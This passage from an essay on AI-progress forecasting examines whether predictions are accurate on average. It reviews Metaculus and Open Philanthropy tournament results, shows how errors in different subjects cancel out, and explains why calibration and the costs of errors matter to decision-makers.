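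Forecasters also choose their own questions. At the start of 2018 Brooks almost predicted when Bitcoin, then worth over $12,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he knew little about the subject, a decision he now calls wise. He also made no prediction about how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, and the growth in launches later surprised him. His annual scorecard includes neither misjudgement, although both would have been errors of too much caution about a technology. Cotra points out that she chose tasks for her 2026 list that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

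### Metaculus's questions about AI

Metaculus's record is less selective than a list of famous remarks because the site records questions and forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Three reviews have covered its AI questions, with some overlap.

The earliest, Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), used the users' combined forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Of 41 questions asking when something would happen, only seven had an answer, and in six of those the event had come earlier than forecast. Dillon recognized that this was a biased sample, so he also checked the open questions. The forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time he checked. Their probabilities implied that about six to eight of those 11 would have happened, but only four had. The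 apparent underestimate of the pace of progress became a slight overestimate, though a commenter thought that one more event should have counted.

He found another overestimate in 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would occur by a certain date. The forecasts implied that about 17 or 18 of the developments would occur in time, but 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer occurring would have been about 1 in 40. The questions were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than a 1 in 40 chance would imply.

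The Brier score did not show this because it ignores the direction of errors. It was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected from forecasters with perfectly accurate probabilities.

On the 16 questions with numerical answers, AI progress was faster than forecast in eight cases and slower in eight, so the errors were evenly balanced. But the forecasters were far too sure of themselves. They had also given a range for each number that should have contained the answer half the time, and only two of the 16 answers fell inside their ranges. If the ranges had been accurate and the questions independent, two or fewer would have fallen inside about one time in 480. Some of the surprises had little to do with AI research. In one case cryptocurrency miners had driven up the price of graphics chips, and in others nobody seemed to have tried to beat a record.

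Metaculus (2023) defended its record with a larger set of questions. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with a good record scored 0.182. Both did better than always saying 50%. On 88 questions about quantities, the users also did much better than someone who considered every value in the allowed range equally likely. Metaculus has an interest in a good result, but it did not overstate the evidence that its probabilities were accurate. In its simulation, perfectly accurate probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so 64 questions are too few to show whether the users' probabilities were accurate.

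The most direct test of the cancellation argument is an analysis that Javier Prieto wrote for Open Philanthropy (2023). In 2019 the funder had commissioned a tournament with 111 questions on AI progress and prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. When Prieto pooled these, he found no sign of bias in either direction. When he separated them by subject, a different picture emerged:

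| Subject | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of papers published | Too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

The errors did cancel, then, but only because the organizers happened to ask a certain mix of questions. Suppose that forecasts of benchmark scores are too low by an average of $b$, that all others are too high by an average of $c$, and that benchmarks make up a share $w$ of the questions. The overall average is

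$$\text{mean error} = (1-w)\,c - w\,b$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 10 points, an even mix gives an average of zero, while a list that is three-quarters benchmarks gives −5. An organizer can get any average between −10 and +10 by changing only the mix.

The forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high. When a result fell below the middle of the forecast range, it was more likely to land in the bottom tenth than in the four-tenths above it. Prieto also doubted whether all the questions were about AI. For example, one measure of computing power mostly covered supercomputers that scientists use for numerical simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend on when conferences take place.

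In a comment on the forum version, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked whether the difference between subjects was a statistical accident or a lasting bias. The forecasts for 2025 give a partial answer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasts of benchmark scores were again somewhat too low on average, mostly because of two benchmarks. But AI companies' revenue was almost twice as high as forecast, so the error on economic questions had changed direction. The comparison is rough because the forecasters and the economic measures were different. Still, anyone who had lowered all their economic forecasts because of the tournament would have underestimated revenue by even more.

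### What a decision-maker needs

"Right on average" can mean at least three things:

- **No bias overall:** the signed errors average zero across all forecasts.
- **No bias within each field:** they average zero for cars, for language models and so on, taken separately.
- **Calibration:** the probabilities match how often things happen. In a definition by the statistician Philip Dawid that Lehmann quotes, about 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance actually occur.

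A forecaster can be unbiased overall without being well calibrated, or be both and still fail to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of 20 events, ten about language and ten about robots, and all the language events happen but none of the robot events do. Half of the 20 events happened, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has no overall bias. But the forecasts were 50 points too low on language and 50 points too high on robots, so they were no help in choosing between the two fields. The researchers of 2016 did only slightly better than this kind of flat forecast. On Dillon's 16 numerical questions, the forecasts were not too high or too low overall, but their ranges were much too narrow.

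Forecasts that are unbiased overall are enough for a few people, such as an investor with equal stakes in many AI fields, whose gains in one offset losses in another. But most decisions concern one field. A hospital that trains too few radiologists is not helped by mathematicians having made the opposite mistake. It needs calibrated probabilities about radiology that also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. This is the hardest kind of accuracy to check, because a single field may produce only a few outcomes to check forecasts against in ten years. For artificial general intelligence there are none, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, so nobody has a track record of predicting it.

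Equal errors can also have very unequal costs. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to protect itself against an AI-assisted break-in that would cost it $20 million. If the protection always works, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a break-in is above 5%. Say the true chance is 10%. With a forecast of 18%, the company correctly buys the protection, but with a forecast of 2%, it saves the $1 million and accepts an expected loss of $2 million. The two forecasts are equally far from the truth and their errors average zero, but only the low one leads to the wrong decision.
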